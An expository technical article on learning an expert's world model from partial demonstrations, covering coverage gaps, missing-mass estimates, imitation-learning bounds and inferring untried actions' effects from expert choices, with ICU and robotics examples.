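# Learning an Expert's World Model from Partial Demonstrations

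## A world model with parts that no demonstration shows

Learning an expert's world model from partial demonstrations means using recordings of someone skilled at a task to work out how the task's environment responds to actions. Each demonstration records the sequence of situations the expert was in and the actions the expert took. The demonstrations are partial because nobody visits every situation or tries every action, so the learner (usually a computer program) has to make predictions about the rest. The problem arises where experiments are dangerous or expensive but records of competent practice exist, usually in medicine and robotics.

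In *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning*, Benac, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used records of intensive care patients with dangerously low blood pressure. They sorted the patients' conditions into a limited number of types by oxygen ratio, blood pressure, creatinine (a marker of kidney function) and level of consciousness. In one of these conditions, clinicians never prescribed intravenous treatment, so the records contain no direct evidence of what it would have done. A program that estimates outcomes by counting has no cases to count there, so it falls back on assuming that every next condition, good or bad, is equally likely.

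Gaps like this one can make up most of a model. ICU-Sepsis, a widely used test bed built from hospital records, has 713 patient states and 25 treatments, which makes 17,825 combinations. Its builders estimated outcomes only for treatments that appear in the records more than 20 times in a given state. That covers 2,238 combinations, about one in eight, and the outcomes for the other 15,587 have to come from an assumed rule. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (Alif, Mustari and Afrin, 2026) compares two such rules. Choosing treatments at random saves 78% of patients if rarely given treatments are assumed to work like the average of the common ones, but only about 1% if they are assumed to kill the patient. It is impossible to tell from the records which figure is closer to the truth.

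### The basic terms, on a two-state example

Suppose a patient's blood pressure is either low or stable. While it is low, the clinician can give drug A or drug B. Once it is stable, the clinician only monitors it, and it stays stable. In the records, the patient received drug A three times. The pressure became stable twice and stayed low once. Nobody gave drug B. Herman's 2020 doctoral thesis, *Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics in Inverse Reinforcement Learning Problems*, uses an example with the same structure but no medical setting.

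"Low" and "stable" are *states*, and the drugs are *actions*. The *transition model*, or dynamics, gives the probability $T(s' \mid s,a)$ that taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. Counting gives drug A a 2/3 chance of stabilising the patient. A *reward* is a number that scores each step, such as 1 for an hour in the stable state and 0 for an hour in the low state. The *discount* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, a reward one hour away counts for 0.9 of its size and a reward two hours away for 0.81. A *policy* is a rule that assigns each state an action, or a probability for each action.

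The quantity that ties these together is the *action value*, or Q-value: the total discounted reward to expect from taking an action now and acting well afterwards. It satisfies

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

With the numbers above, being stable is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and giving drug A in the low state is worth about 8.57. The value of giving drug B depends on how often it works, which nobody has observed. If B works one time in three, giving it once and then returning to A is worth 8.14, so the clinician is right to prefer A. If B works nine times in ten, the same plan is worth 8.90, and the clinician has been making a mistake.

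Counting gives a poor estimate for drug B. The usual method adds a small constant to every count so that no probability is zero, and with no observations this gives B a one-half chance of working. This does no harm here, because one half is less than drug A's 2/3. But if drug A had worked only twice in five attempts, the same method would have ranked the untried drug above the one the clinicians chose every time. A learner that assumes the clinicians choose well has reason to reject that ranking, and most methods in this field start from that idea.

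A learner that only has to repeat the clinicians' work could copy their policy without learning anything about drug B. Knowing about drug B becomes important when the goal changes. Benac and colleagues point out that clinical objectives vary between hospitals and between doctors, while the physiology stays much the same. They test for this with *transfer tasks*, in which a new reward makes good behaviour depend on actions that the demonstrations did not show. In one of these tasks, set on a simulated five-by-five grid, a barrier that carries a penalty has moved, so the traveller's old route is no longer a good one.

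Many of the methods come from a related problem, *inverse reinforcement learning*, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for a policy that does well under a given reward, whereas the inverse problem is to find a reward that would make observed behaviour sensible. This is useful because, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (Herman, Gindele and colleagues, 2016) describes, a reward is a compact description of the expert's goal and carries over to new environments more easily than copied behaviour. However, most of these methods need the transition model in advance.

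If the learner in the two-state example does not know the reward, the same behaviour supports opposite interpretations. The expert may want the second state, and drug B reaches it less than 2/3 of the time. Or the expert may want to remain in the first state, and avoids B because B leaves it more than 2/3 of the time. Both interpretations fit the three observations equally well. Herman reports that most people in an informal survey thought the expert wanted the second state, although nothing in the demonstrations favours that interpretation. The thesis also gives a household example, in which the owner of a new robot shows it a route around the carpet because the carpet slows the robot down. If the robot has never been on the carpet and treats all floors as equally fast, it will conclude that its owner likes it to travel close to the walls.

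### Why skill leaves holes

The missing combinations are absent because the expert is competent, rather than by chance, so more recordings from the same expert mostly repeat what is already there. Herman gives the example of a good driver, who sees a hazard coming and slows down, so hours of good driving contain very little emergency braking and few evasive manoeuvres. More generally, Herman and colleagues write that demonstrations show desired behaviour in desired states.

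Recent robotics research gives some idea of how models fill such gaps. In robotics, a "world model" is a model trained to predict the results of a sequence of actions, often as generated video. In one case from *MiraBench* (2026), a test suite for these models, a real attempt to lift a milk carton failed, but the model, trained mostly on successful manipulation, generated a clean lift. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect more systematically in *World Models Dream of Success*. They altered successful action sequences, ran the altered versions to see which failed, and had the models predict the outcomes. In tests with a physical robot arm, 90% of the predictions for failing actions looked like success when the models had been fine-tuned only on successful demonstrations.

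They explain that when the data contain only one action for each context, a model can ignore the action and still predict its outcome perfectly. The resulting errors can be too optimistic or too pessimistic. On one set of simulated tasks, a model fine-tuned on the official data predicted success for 80% of the failing sequences. On another, the same model predicted failure for almost everything, including 99% of the sequences that succeeded. A learner therefore cannot correct such a model by lowering all its predictions of success.

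The direct remedy is to collect failures. *WorldGuide* (2026) argues that a world model must observe non-expert executions to capture the complete transition distribution, and gets them from deliberately perturbed simulations and half-trained controllers. Xu and colleagues trained on failures from their own runs, and false predictions of success on the first set of tasks fell from 80% to between 30% and 43%. This is practical when a robot arm is handling a cup, but hospitals will not give patients bad treatments to fill in missing transitions, so in medicine the learner has to get more out of the demonstrations it already has.

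### Three reasons for an empty cell

A state-action pair is *covered* if it occurs in the data and *uncovered* otherwise. Every uncovered pair has a count of zero, but what a learner may conclude from that zero depends on why the pair is missing from the data.

One possibility, as with drug B, is an action that the expert never took in a state the expert did visit. The expert was in that state perhaps fifty times and chose something else each time. If the action was available (the pharmacy stocked the drug) and the expert is good, this is evidence that the action is no better than the ones the expert took.

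Demonstrations reveal much less about a state that the expert never visited, because every action there is uncovered and no choice is recorded. The only evidence comes from neighbouring states, where the expert may have chosen not to enter it. The owner's detour suggests that crossing the carpet is slower than going around it, but it doesn't show which way a robot already in the middle of the carpet should turn. If the expert never started near the state, even this indirect evidence is missing.

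The remaining possibility is a sampling gap, where the expert does take the action but the recording was too short to include it. The zero then doesn't reflect the expert's judgement, and a learner that treats it as avoidance builds an error into the model. Clinical records are prone to a similar problem. In ICU-Sepsis, the threshold of 20 groups treatments that clinicians never gave with treatments they gave a dozen times. Alif and colleagues calculate that the clinicians' own policy has a 48% chance of using at least one treatment below the threshold during a patient's stay. Assuming that such treatments are fatal lowers the clinicians' survival rate from 78% to 42%, but this drop is not evidence that the clinicians chose badly.

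Benac and colleagues run the same risk, since they use the actions recorded in a state as a proxy for the good actions there. If a state appears in the records only once, every action except the one taken looks rejected. This cannot happen in the states selected for their synthetic test data, because the procedure they describe samples every near-optimal action in each one. Hospital data are not guaranteed to include all of these actions. Counting how often each state was visited helps distinguish actions that experts avoided from actions that are missing by chance. The next section discusses how to measure coverage.

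### What is true and what the expert believes

The argument from avoidance is limited because the clinician passed over drug B on the *belief* that it works less well, and that belief can be wrong. We therefore need to distinguish two transition models. The *real dynamics* describe how the environment behaves, while the *believed dynamics* are the ones the expert acts on and are, strictly speaking, the expert's world model.

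Even skilled performers can act on a model that differs from the real dynamics. Golub, Yu and Chase (2015), in *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control*, trained two rhesus monkeys to move a computer cursor by brain activity alone. The experimenters chose the rule that converted neural activity into cursor movement, so they knew the real dynamics exactly. The monkeys hit nearly all their targets, in under a second on average. Yet the rule each monkey was acting on, as estimated from the neural recordings, differed from the true one, and the mismatch explained roughly 65% of the errors in movement. People also use mistaken models. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, cite a classic finding that human judgements about thrown objects tend to neglect inertia, and argue that much behaviour that looks clumsy is close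 to optimal under the person's own mistaken model.

Demonstrations carry information about both the real dynamics and the dynamics the expert believes in. In the formulation of Herman and colleagues, the recorded next states come from the real dynamics, while the recorded actions come from the expert's policy, which depends on the reward and the believed dynamics. For a covered pair, the learner has both kinds of evidence. For an uncovered pair, no next state is recorded, so the learner can only draw inferences from the expert's choices. Strictly, those inferences are about what the expert believes, and they are true of the world only to the extent that the expert's beliefs are right. Every method that fills gaps by reasoning from what the expert avoids depends on that condition.

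Which model a learner needs depends on its task. To act well, it needs the real dynamics, because they determine how the environment responds. To predict what the expert will do in a given state, it needs the believed dynamics and the expert's reward. To predict a whole course of events, it needs both models, because the expert chooses actions based on the believed dynamics, while the real dynamics determine the results. Inferring the expert's goals also requires the believed dynamics. Reddy and colleagues observe that standard inverse reinforcement learning, which treats the two models as one, learns the wrong reward from a person who is mistaken about the dynamics, because it attributes the effects of the mistake to the person's preferences. A system that assists a person has to use the believed dynamics to infer the person's goal and the real dynamics to achieve it.

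### A short history

Herman's thesis credits Phatak and colleagues with the earliest attempt to estimate dynamics from an expert's behaviour under a known reward. Later methods build on a line of work that began with Golub, Chase and Yu's *Learning an Internal Dynamics Model from Control Demonstration* (2013), which recovered a monkey's believed dynamics from its control of a cursor, given the targets. In 2016 Herman and colleagues no longer required a known goal and estimated reward and dynamics together. Their problem statement distinguishes the expert's believed dynamics from the real ones, but their experiments set the two equal. Reddy and colleagues returned to training tasks with known rewards, which let them handle continuous states, and tested their method on people playing a lunar-landing game. In 2026 Benac and colleagues estimated the real dynamics instead of the expert's beliefs.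 They replaced the earlier probabilistic model of the expert's choices with hard constraints on which actions must be better than others, and they estimate a distribution over transition models rather than a single best guess. Their method allows the expert to be slightly suboptimal, but only as measured against the real dynamics, so it has no separate way to represent an expert who acts competently on mistaken beliefs.

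## Measuring what the demonstrations leave out

The learner first counts how often the expert visited each state, how often the expert took each action there, and how often each next state followed. Suppose an environment has 50 states with four actions each, or 200 state-action pairs, and a 75-step demonstration visits 30 of the states and uses 38 different pairs. Of the 162 missing pairs, 82 are untaken actions in states the expert visited, and 80 belong to the 20 states the expert never entered.

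The totals don't show how much the gaps matter, because the expert might visit the 20 missing states every week or never. The learner therefore also needs to estimate how often the expert, behaving as before, would enter a state that is not yet in the table. Statisticians call this quantity the *missing mass*.

### How often the expert would enter an unseen state

Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the classic estimate of the missing mass. The *Good-Turing estimate* is the number of states that appear exactly once, divided by the number of steps. If 12 of the 30 observed states appear exactly once in the 75 steps, the estimate is 12/75, or 16%. The 20 unseen states make up 40% of the environment, but by this estimate the expert would spend only 16% of the time in them.

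Counting the states that appear once shows how many steps would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 74. If we remove each of the 75 steps in turn and check whether its state occurs among the rest, we find exactly 12 whose state does not. If the steps are independent draws and state $s$ has probability $p_s$, the expected missing mass after $n$ steps is $\sum_s p_s(1-p_s)^n$, while the expected value of the estimate is $\sum_s p_s(1-p_s)^{n-1}$. On average, the estimate is slightly too high, by at most $1/n$, because each check uses one step fewer than the full record. *Partitioning the Sample Space for a More Precise Shannon Entropy Estimation* (2025) notes that the original derivation, which treated the sample size as random, did not reveal this bias.

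Dependence between steps causes much larger errors. A patient who is in one condition at noon is usually still in it at one o'clock, so even rare conditions tend to appear several times in a row, and few states appear exactly once. *Next-token functional estimation* (2026) gives an example in which a process picks a state at random from a very large set, repeats it at least twice, and then picks again. Only the first and last runs, which the recording may cut short, can produce a state that appears once. If each run lasts two, three or four steps with equal probability, then over 75 steps the Good-Turing estimate is at most 2/75, or 2.7%. The real chance that the next step is new is about one in three, since runs last three steps on average and nearly every new run brings a new state. A longer recording makes the estimate worse, because the estimate moves towards zero while the real chance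 stays the same. *Just Wing It* (2024) proves that the same failure occurs in "sticky" processes, which tend to stay in the same state, and constructs a different estimator that converges for a single long sequence.

The estimate can also be too high. If an expert follows one fixed route through 75 different states, every state appears once and the estimate is 100%, even though a second recording would show nothing new.

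With many separate recordings, the learner can avoid the problem by comparing them at the same time step. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) defines the missing mass separately for each step. The sixth hour of one patient's stay is independent of the sixth hour of another's, even though the hours within each stay are not independent. If 8 of 50 patients were each in a condition that no other patient shared at hour six, the Good-Turing estimate for that hour is again 16%, and this time the samples are independent, as the estimate requires. The paper also shows that the expected missing mass at any time step is at most $\frac{4}{9}|S|/N$, for $|S|$ states and $N$ recordings. For the 713 patient states of ICU-Sepsis, this bound falls below 5% only after about 6,340 patients. The bound covers the worst possible spread of patients over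 states, so a real hospital may need far fewer.

Even a perfect estimate of the missing mass covers only the states the expert is likely to visit. A learner that chooses one different action can end up in a part of the environment that the expert avoids, where nearly all states may be unseen. Applying the estimate to state-action pairs instead of states doesn't help. If clinicians never give drug B, more recordings won't show it, so the estimated chance of a new pair can fall to zero while the effect of drug B remains unknown.

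### What counting gives for an untried action

To plan, the learner has to turn the table of counts into a transition model. The usual formula is

$$\hat T(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{n(s,a,s') + \alpha}{n(s,a) + \alpha |S|},$$

where $n(s,a,s')$ is the number of times that action $a$ in state $s$ led to $s'$, $n(s,a)$ is the number of times the expert took $a$ in $s$, and $\alpha$ is the small constant added to every count, a step known as *smoothing*. For an uncovered pair the formula reduces to $1/|S|$ for every next state, which is where the one-half for drug B came from. This uniform guess is the same for any $\alpha$, so tuning the constant cannot improve it.

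The constant does affect covered pairs. On a grid of 25 cells, suppose an action has led to the same cell all three times it was taken. With $\alpha = 1$ the model gives that cell a probability of only 14%, and with $\alpha = 0.01$ it gives 93%. A large constant therefore worsens the model's predictions for covered pairs without adding any information about uncovered ones.

A plan based on the uniform guess may never reach the goal. On a five-by-five grid, the guess gives an untried action a 4% chance of ending in each cell, however far away. Suppose the goal is in one corner, reaching it gives a reward of 1 and ends the trip, the discount is 0.9, and the model is right about every move the expert made. From the opposite corner, eight moves away, the ordinary route is worth $0.9^7$, or about 0.48. Jumping to a random cell and walking from there would be worth about 0.67, because the average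 cell is only four moves from the goal. If the expert never tried walking into the wall, the planner will therefore choose that action. The traveller actually stays in the same corner, and the planner keeps choosing the same action.

The same thing happens in each of the ten cells five or more moves from the goal, provided the cell has an untried action. Closer to the goal, the guess makes untried actions look worse than the expert's route, and the traveller walks to the goal as before. A planner picks the action with the highest value, so overestimating an untried action can draw the traveller off the expert's route, but underestimating one does not.

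*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of 163 works, describes how such a gap can lead to harm. The data contain no outcome for an action, so the model has to extrapolate one. The planner then ranks the action too highly, and carrying it out breaks a safety constraint. The survey also notes that a dataset can contain many observations of a scene but few outcomes for a particular action in it, so its size is a poor guide to its coverage. The gap is most dangerous where the missing transition lies on a safety boundary, such as the edge of a drop, and ordinary measures of task performance don't identify these boundaries.

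The missing mass has the same weakness, since it weights states by how often the expert visits them and not by how much harm they can do. If patients spend one hour in a thousand in cardiac arrest, a record that omits only cardiac arrest has a missing mass of just 0.1%. Average accuracy can hide the problem too. Wang and colleagues observe that a model's confidence may match its errors on average but still be wrong for the plans that get carried out, because the planner selects the predictions that look most attractive. However, the experiments they review on missing coverage measure prediction error and task performance, not how often such gaps cause accidents.

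In the survey, an error is *decision-critical* if it changes a safety-relevant comparison, such as which plan ranks as safest. A similar check works for any choice between actions. On the grid, replacing the uniform guess with the assumption that the traveller stays put changes the plan only in the ten distant cells. By trying several guesses for each uncovered pair, a learner can find where missing data affect the decision without knowing the true outcome. Later sections cover the usual protection, which is to score unknown outcomes as bad, and the measured accuracy of the counting estimate, along with methods that improve on it by using the expert's choices.

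### How far a plan departs from the expert

A new plan is safer to evaluate from old recordings if it keeps to states that the expert often visited. The *coverage coefficient* measures this. Let $d_h^{\pi}(s)$ be the probability that a candidate policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ at step $h$, and let $d_h^{E}(s)$ be the same probability for the expert. The coefficient is the largest ratio between the two:

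$$C = \max_{h,\,s} \frac{d_h^{\pi}(s)}{d_h^{E}(s)},$$

with 0/0 counted as 0.

Suppose an expert driver takes the coast road to work on nine days out of ten and the mountain road on the tenth. A candidate policy that always takes the mountain road is on it ten times as often as the expert, so the coefficient is 10. A hundred recorded days would include about ten drives on the mountain road, which is the only road the candidate uses. Now suppose the candidate always uses a tunnel that the expert never enters. The ratio is 1 divided by 0, so the coefficient is infinite, and it would still be infinite if the candidate used the tunnel on only one day in a thousand.

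The coefficient is useful because it limits how much an error can grow when the learner moves from the expert's states to its own. If $g(s)$ is any loss that is never negative, then at each step

$$\sum_s d_h^{\pi}(s)\, g(s) \;\le\; C \sum_s d_h^{E}(s)\, g(s).$$

If a navigation model delays the driver by an average of two minutes a day over the expert's days, it delays a driver who follows the mountain-road policy by at most 20 minutes a day. The delay reaches 20 minutes when all the model's errors are on the mountain road. The delay from using the tunnel has no limit, because a model can be perfect on every road the expert uses and still be completely wrong about the tunnel.

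Some authors compare state-action pairs instead of states, and the difference matters when learning a transition model. A policy of giving drug B visits only the low and stable conditions, which are both common in the records, so its coefficient over states is finite. Its coefficient over pairs is infinite because the clinicians never gave drug B. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, uses the version for pairs, with the best possible policy as the candidate. When that coefficient is infinite, no method can reliably improve on the recorded behaviour without further assumptions, such as the assumption that the expert chooses well.

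Nobody can calculate the coefficient exactly from recordings. Steier notes that his version depends on the best policy, which is unknown, and the expert's true visiting frequencies are also unknown. Even a count of zero doesn't prove the ratio is infinite, because a state with a 1% chance of appearing in each of 75 independent draws has a 47% chance of never appearing.

### What no learner can avoid losing

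If the missing states are the problem, a cleverer learning method might still make up for them. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that in the worst case it cannot. They study *imitation learning*, in which the learner sees the expert's states and actions but no rewards, and tries to earn as much as the expert does. There are $N$ recordings of $H$ steps each, and each step earns between 0 and 1. For every learning method there is some environment and some expert for which the average loss is at least, up to a constant factor,

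$$\min\left\{H,\ \frac{|S|\,H^2}{N}\right\}.$$

The proof uses an environment in which unseen states are unavoidable. One state is common, one is a dead end, and each of the others turns up with probability $1/(N+1)$ at every step. In each state other than the dead end, exactly one action is right, and it earns 1 and leads to a newly drawn random state. Every other action leads to the dead end, which has no rewards and no way out. The expert always takes the right action, so it never sees the dead end and earns the full $H$.

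The rare states are set to be rare enough that, at any given time step, each has about a 37% chance of appearing in none of the $N$ recordings. The missing mass is then roughly $|S|/(eN)$, where $e$ is about 2.72.

A separate random draw sets the right action in each state at each time step. The recordings show the right action only for the states they contain. Given the recordings, every expert that agrees with them is equally likely, including experts who do opposite things in the unseen states. The learner also has no information about where each action leads. In an unseen state it can only guess, and with two actions it guesses wrong half the time.

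After a wrong guess, the learner earns nothing for the rest of the task. A longer task offers more chances to make that first mistake, and an average mistake loses more, so the expected loss grows roughly with the square of the task's length. With 20 rare states, two actions and 999 recordings, the chance of such a mistake is about 0.37% per step. Even the best learner loses an average of 4.4 points in a 50-step task and 16.5 points in a 100-step task, nearly four times as much. Doubling the number of recordings roughly halves the loss, and doubling the number of states roughly doubles it. Adding more actions also raises the loss because a blind guess is wrong more often, but it can at most double the loss, since a blind guess between two actions is already wrong half the time.

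The bound holds even if the learner can question the expert. A learner that tries a different action falls into the dead end, where the expert's answers are useless. It therefore learns most by following the expert, which gives it the same data as before. *Behaviour cloning*, which simply copies the expert, is already about as good as possible in the worst case. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state and time step, copying the recorded actions and choosing arbitrarily where none were recorded gives a loss of the same order, $|S|H^2/N$.

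Knowing the true transition model helps. Rajaraman and colleagues describe a method that copies the expert in every state found in one half of the recordings. In the remaining states, it uses the known dynamics to choose actions so that its paths through them match those in the other half. Its loss is at most of order $|S|H^{3/2}/N$, which for a task of 100 steps is smaller by a factor of about ten, ignoring constants. This gives some idea of how much a complete world model can help an imitator. But the method also needs the dynamics in unseen states, which the recordings don't contain.

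The lower bound also assumes that unseen states have nothing in common with seen ones. In a hospital, two patients with slightly different blood pressure usually respond to a drug in similar ways, so the bound need not apply to a learner that uses such similarities.

### When the expert explores enough

An expert who visits more states leaves fewer gaps, and a result from July 2026 shows how much difference this can make. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) study learners that start with a set of candidate value functions, each assigning a value to every action in every state. The set is guaranteed to include the expert's own value function. They first prove a lower bound for *offline* learners, which have a fixed set of recordings and no further contact with the expert or the environment. Even with just two candidates and a two-step task, such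 a learner may need a number of recordings proportional to the number of states.

Unlimited recordings may not be enough for a learner that chooses actions only by their candidate values. Viano and colleagues construct a three-state example in which such a learner loses at least a quarter of a point on average, however much data it has. Some actions look equally good, but the expert takes only some of them. The learner divides its choices evenly among all of them, so it regularly reaches a state that no recording contains.

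The lower bound no longer applies if the coverage coefficient is finite for every policy the learner might produce. An existing offline method then comes as close to the expert as required, and the number of recordings it needs depends on the coefficient, the length of the task and the richness of the candidate set, but no longer directly on the number of states. The proof applies the earlier inequality for $g$, where $g(s)$ is now the value lost by following the learner's choice in state $s$ instead of the expert's. The proof needs the expert to be optimal only to ensure that this loss can't be negative.

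The sufficient number of recordings can still be large. In the general guarantee, it grows with the fourth power of the coverage coefficient, so a coefficient of 10 multiplies it by 10,000. If the set of candidate value functions also contains every mixture of its members, the factor is 100. The number of states can also matter indirectly, since a set that contains every possible value function gets richer as states are added.

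The result removes the lower bound that Viano and colleagues proved themselves, but the 2020 lower bound still stands because it applies to a learner with no candidate value functions to start from. Viano and colleagues also don't consider the coverage condition easy to satisfy in practice. An optimal expert has no reason to try inferior actions, so it covers many states only if several actions are equally good, or if chance and varied starting points lead it there.

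## What an untaken action tells the learner

When an expert repeatedly passes over an available action, this is evidence that the action is no better than the ones the expert takes. A learner can write this evidence as an inequality that constrains the missing part of the transition model.

Suppose that in state $s$ the expert takes action $a$ and never takes $b$. If the expert always picks an action with the highest value, then $Q(s,a) \ge Q(s,b)$. This allows ties, so a model in which $b$ has exactly the same effects as $a$ would pass. Benac and colleagues exclude ties by adding a *margin* $\epsilon$, the smallest amount by which they assume a rejected action to be worse than a chosen one:

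$$Q(s,a) - Q(s,b) \ge \epsilon.$$

Substituting the definition of the action value turns this into a condition on the transition model. If $V(s')$ is the highest action value available in state $s'$, then

$$R(s,a) - R(s,b) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \big[T(s' \mid s,a) - T(s' \mid s,b)\big]\, V(s') \;\ge\; \epsilon.$$

In the simplest case, the learner knows the rewards and can count how often $a$ led to each next state. An optimal expert earns $V(s')$ on average from each state $s'$, so $V(s')$ depends only on actions the expert takes. If the recordings cover the next states well, $T(\cdot \mid s,b)$ is the only unknown. But $b$ may lead to states the expert never visited, and the values of those states depend on other unknown parts of the model. The next two sections describe methods that estimate the values and the transition model together.

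### A bound on one probability

Suppose action $a$ reaches a goal worth 10 with probability 0.8 and otherwise reaches a dead end worth 0. There are no immediate rewards and the discount is 0.9, so the value of $a$ is 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 = 7.2. The untaken action $b$ reaches the goal with an unknown probability $p$ and otherwise reaches the same dead end, so its value is $9p$. With a margin of 0.9, $9p$ is at most 6.3, so $p$ is at most 0.7.

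The inequality shows only that $p$ is at most 0.7, so action $b$ might work seven times in ten, or never. A learner that considered every value of $p$ equally likely beforehand should now consider every value from 0 to 0.7 equally likely, which gives an average of 0.35. The counting method's guess of 0.5 already satisfies the bound, so a learner that changes its model only where the expert's choices contradict it would keep that guess. If $a$ worked only four times in ten, its value would be 3.6 and the bound would be 0.3, which excludes the guess.

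The bound on $p$ is accurate only if the other numbers in the inequality are. If $a$ works 60% of the time and the learner's estimate of 80% came from a lucky run, the correct bound is 0.5. The bound also depends on immediate rewards. If $b$ is painful and the pain lowers the patient's reward by 2 points, the value of $b$ is $9p - 2$, and the bound rises to about 0.92. An expert may therefore avoid a treatment because it hurts more than the usual one, even though it works better, and a learner that leaves the pain out of the reward will conclude that the treatment works badly.

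Part of the bound also comes from the margin. With no margin it would be 0.8. Benac and colleagues use the same number $\epsilon$ to assume both that a chosen action is at most $\epsilon$ worse than the best one and that a rejected action is at least $\epsilon$ worse than every chosen one. If the learner assumed only that the expert's choice is within 0.9 of the best, $b$ could be worth up to 8.1, and $p$ could be as high as 0.9. Adding the assumption of a gap between chosen and rejected actions lowers the bound from 0.9 to 0.7, but recordings of $a$ cannot confirm that the gap exists, however many there are.

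### Hard and soft readings of the same choices

The inequality is a *hard* reading of the expert's behaviour, since it completely excludes any model that breaks it. Herman and colleagues and Reddy and colleagues use a *soft* reading, in which the expert sometimes makes mistakes but makes costly ones less often. The probability of choosing an action rises with the exponential of its value:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\lambda\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(Q(s,a')/\lambda\big)}.$$

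The number $\lambda$ is the *temperature*. As it approaches zero, the expert always takes the best action, and when it is very large, the expert chooses almost at random.

With a temperature of 1, the chance of choosing $a$ in the example is $1/(1+e^{9p-7.2})$. The chance of choosing it ten times in a row is about 0.99 if $p = 0$, 0.52 if $p = 0.5$ and 0.03 if $p = 0.7$. *Maximum likelihood* estimation picks the value of $p$ that makes the recorded choices most probable. Here that value is zero, which means $b$ always fails, although nobody has seen $b$ fail. The estimate is also zero at any other temperature and after a single observation, because lowering $p$ always makes the choice of $a$ more probable.

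This extreme conclusion comes mostly from keeping only the best value of $p$. At $p = 0.3$ the likelihood is still 0.90, so the choices hardly distinguish 0.3 from zero. If the learner instead averages over all values of $p$, weighting each by its likelihood, it gets about 0.26, not far from the 0.35 of the hard reading.

When $b$ could lead to many states, the recorded choices are most probable if it always leads to the one with the lowest value. Benac and colleagues report a result that fits this pattern. They compared two fitted models' predictions for the intravenous treatment that clinicians never gave in one condition. The soft method of Herman and colleagues put all the probability on a single next condition. The model with hard constraints spread it over several conditions in which blood pressure and creatinine improved or stayed the same. Benac and colleagues call the first prediction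 unrealistic, given the complexity of the body's response and the amount of missing data. But nobody knows what the treatment would have done, and they note that the second prediction is close to uniform because of the starting assumption and the lack of data. The comparison therefore shows that the soft method was overconfident, but not that the other model was accurate.

The two readings also differ when the expert takes both actions. Suppose the expert takes $a$ nine times and $b$ once, ignoring how that one attempt turned out. Under the hard reading, both actions count as good, so their values must be within 0.9 of each other, and $p$ must lie between 0.7 and 0.9. Under the soft reading, the nine-to-one ratio implies a difference in value of about 2.2, and the most likely $p$ is 0.56.

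Which estimate is better depends on why the expert rarely took $b$. If the two actions are equally good and the expert usually takes $a$ out of habit, the true $p$ is 0.8. The hard reading includes this value, and the soft estimate is much too low. Benac and colleagues argue that this is common in medicine, because clinicians choose among drugs with similar effects without ranking them. But if $b$ works only 30% of the time and the expert took it by mistake, the hard reading excludes the true value, and the soft estimate is closer. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that Ziebart and colleagues raised a similar objection to earlier margin-based methods in 2010. Those methods assume that the demonstrated behavior is clearly better than the alternatives, but real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes suboptimal.

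Using frequency as a measure of value can also reverse a ranking. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, prove this for learning rewards from several people of different skill. In their two-action example, one demonstrator takes the right action at least three times in four, and the others always take the wrong one. If there are enough of the others, the soft estimate ranks the wrong action higher, even though the learner has a correct upper limit on how far each demonstrator is from optimal.

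### One inequality for 24 unknown numbers

So far $b$ has had only two possible outcomes. On a grid with 25 states, $b$ could lead to any of them, so describing its effects takes 25 probabilities. Because these add up to 1, only 24 are free. The expert's preference for $a$ over $b$ still gives only one inequality. In the example, the expected value of the state that follows $b$ must be at most 7.

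Actions with very different outcomes can have the same expected value. Suppose there is also a halfway state worth 5. Action $b$ might reach the goal 70% of the time and the dead end 30%, or it might reach the goal 40% of the time and the halfway state 60%. The expected value is 7 in both cases, so seeing an expert avoid $b$ gives the learner no reason to prefer one description over the other.

The difference matters when the reward changes. If the halfway state is worth 9 in a new task, $a$ is still worth 7.2. Under the first description, $b$ is worth 6.3 and remains a bad choice, but under the second it is worth 8.46 and becomes the best action. The learner cannot tell from the old demonstrations which description is true, because the inequality used the old values of the states.

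If the learner watches the same expert do the new task and the expert still avoids $b$, then the expected next value of $b$ must be at most 7 under the new values too. The second description gives 9.4, so it would be wrong. Each task that values the states differently can add another such inequality, but there is a limit to how much the learner can infer from them. Batra (2026), in *From Optimal Actions to World Models*, supposes that the learner knows the best actions for every possible reward that depends on the state and the action. With 25 states and four actions in each, a transition model has 2,400 free numbers. If every transition has some chance of occurring, even this knowledge leaves a family of models with 600 free numbers. These models all have the same best actions for every such reward, but they predict different next states. Batra notes that ordinary data may show only one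 chosen action in each visited state, for a handful of tasks.

### When a missing action was never rejected

This assumes that the expert rejected $b$, but $b$ could also be missing by chance. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are equally good and the expert picks between them at random. After three visits, there is a 25% chance, 2 × (1/2)³, that the expert has never taken one of them. If that action is $b$, the learner concludes that $p$ is at most 0.7 when it is 0.8. With 20 such states, each visited three times, the learner would infer five false constraints on average.

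If the expert takes both good actions equally often, the chance that one is still unseen after ten visits is only 0.2%. A good action can stay unseen for much longer if the expert rarely takes it. If the expert takes $b$ on 10% of visits, the chance that $b$ is still unseen is 73% after three visits and doesn't fall below 5% until the 29th.

Three visits to a state is a realistic number, since each set of grid recordings that Benac and colleagues generated has 75 steps for 25 states. A hard constraint is equally strict after one visit and after a thousand. To avoid false constraints, a learner could impose the inequality only in states with enough visits, but it would then have fewer constraints. The soft reading accounts for the number of visits automatically. After three choices of $a$, a tie between the actions has a likelihood of 1/8, compared with almost 1 if $b$ never works, so the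 learner gives the tie less weight without excluding it.

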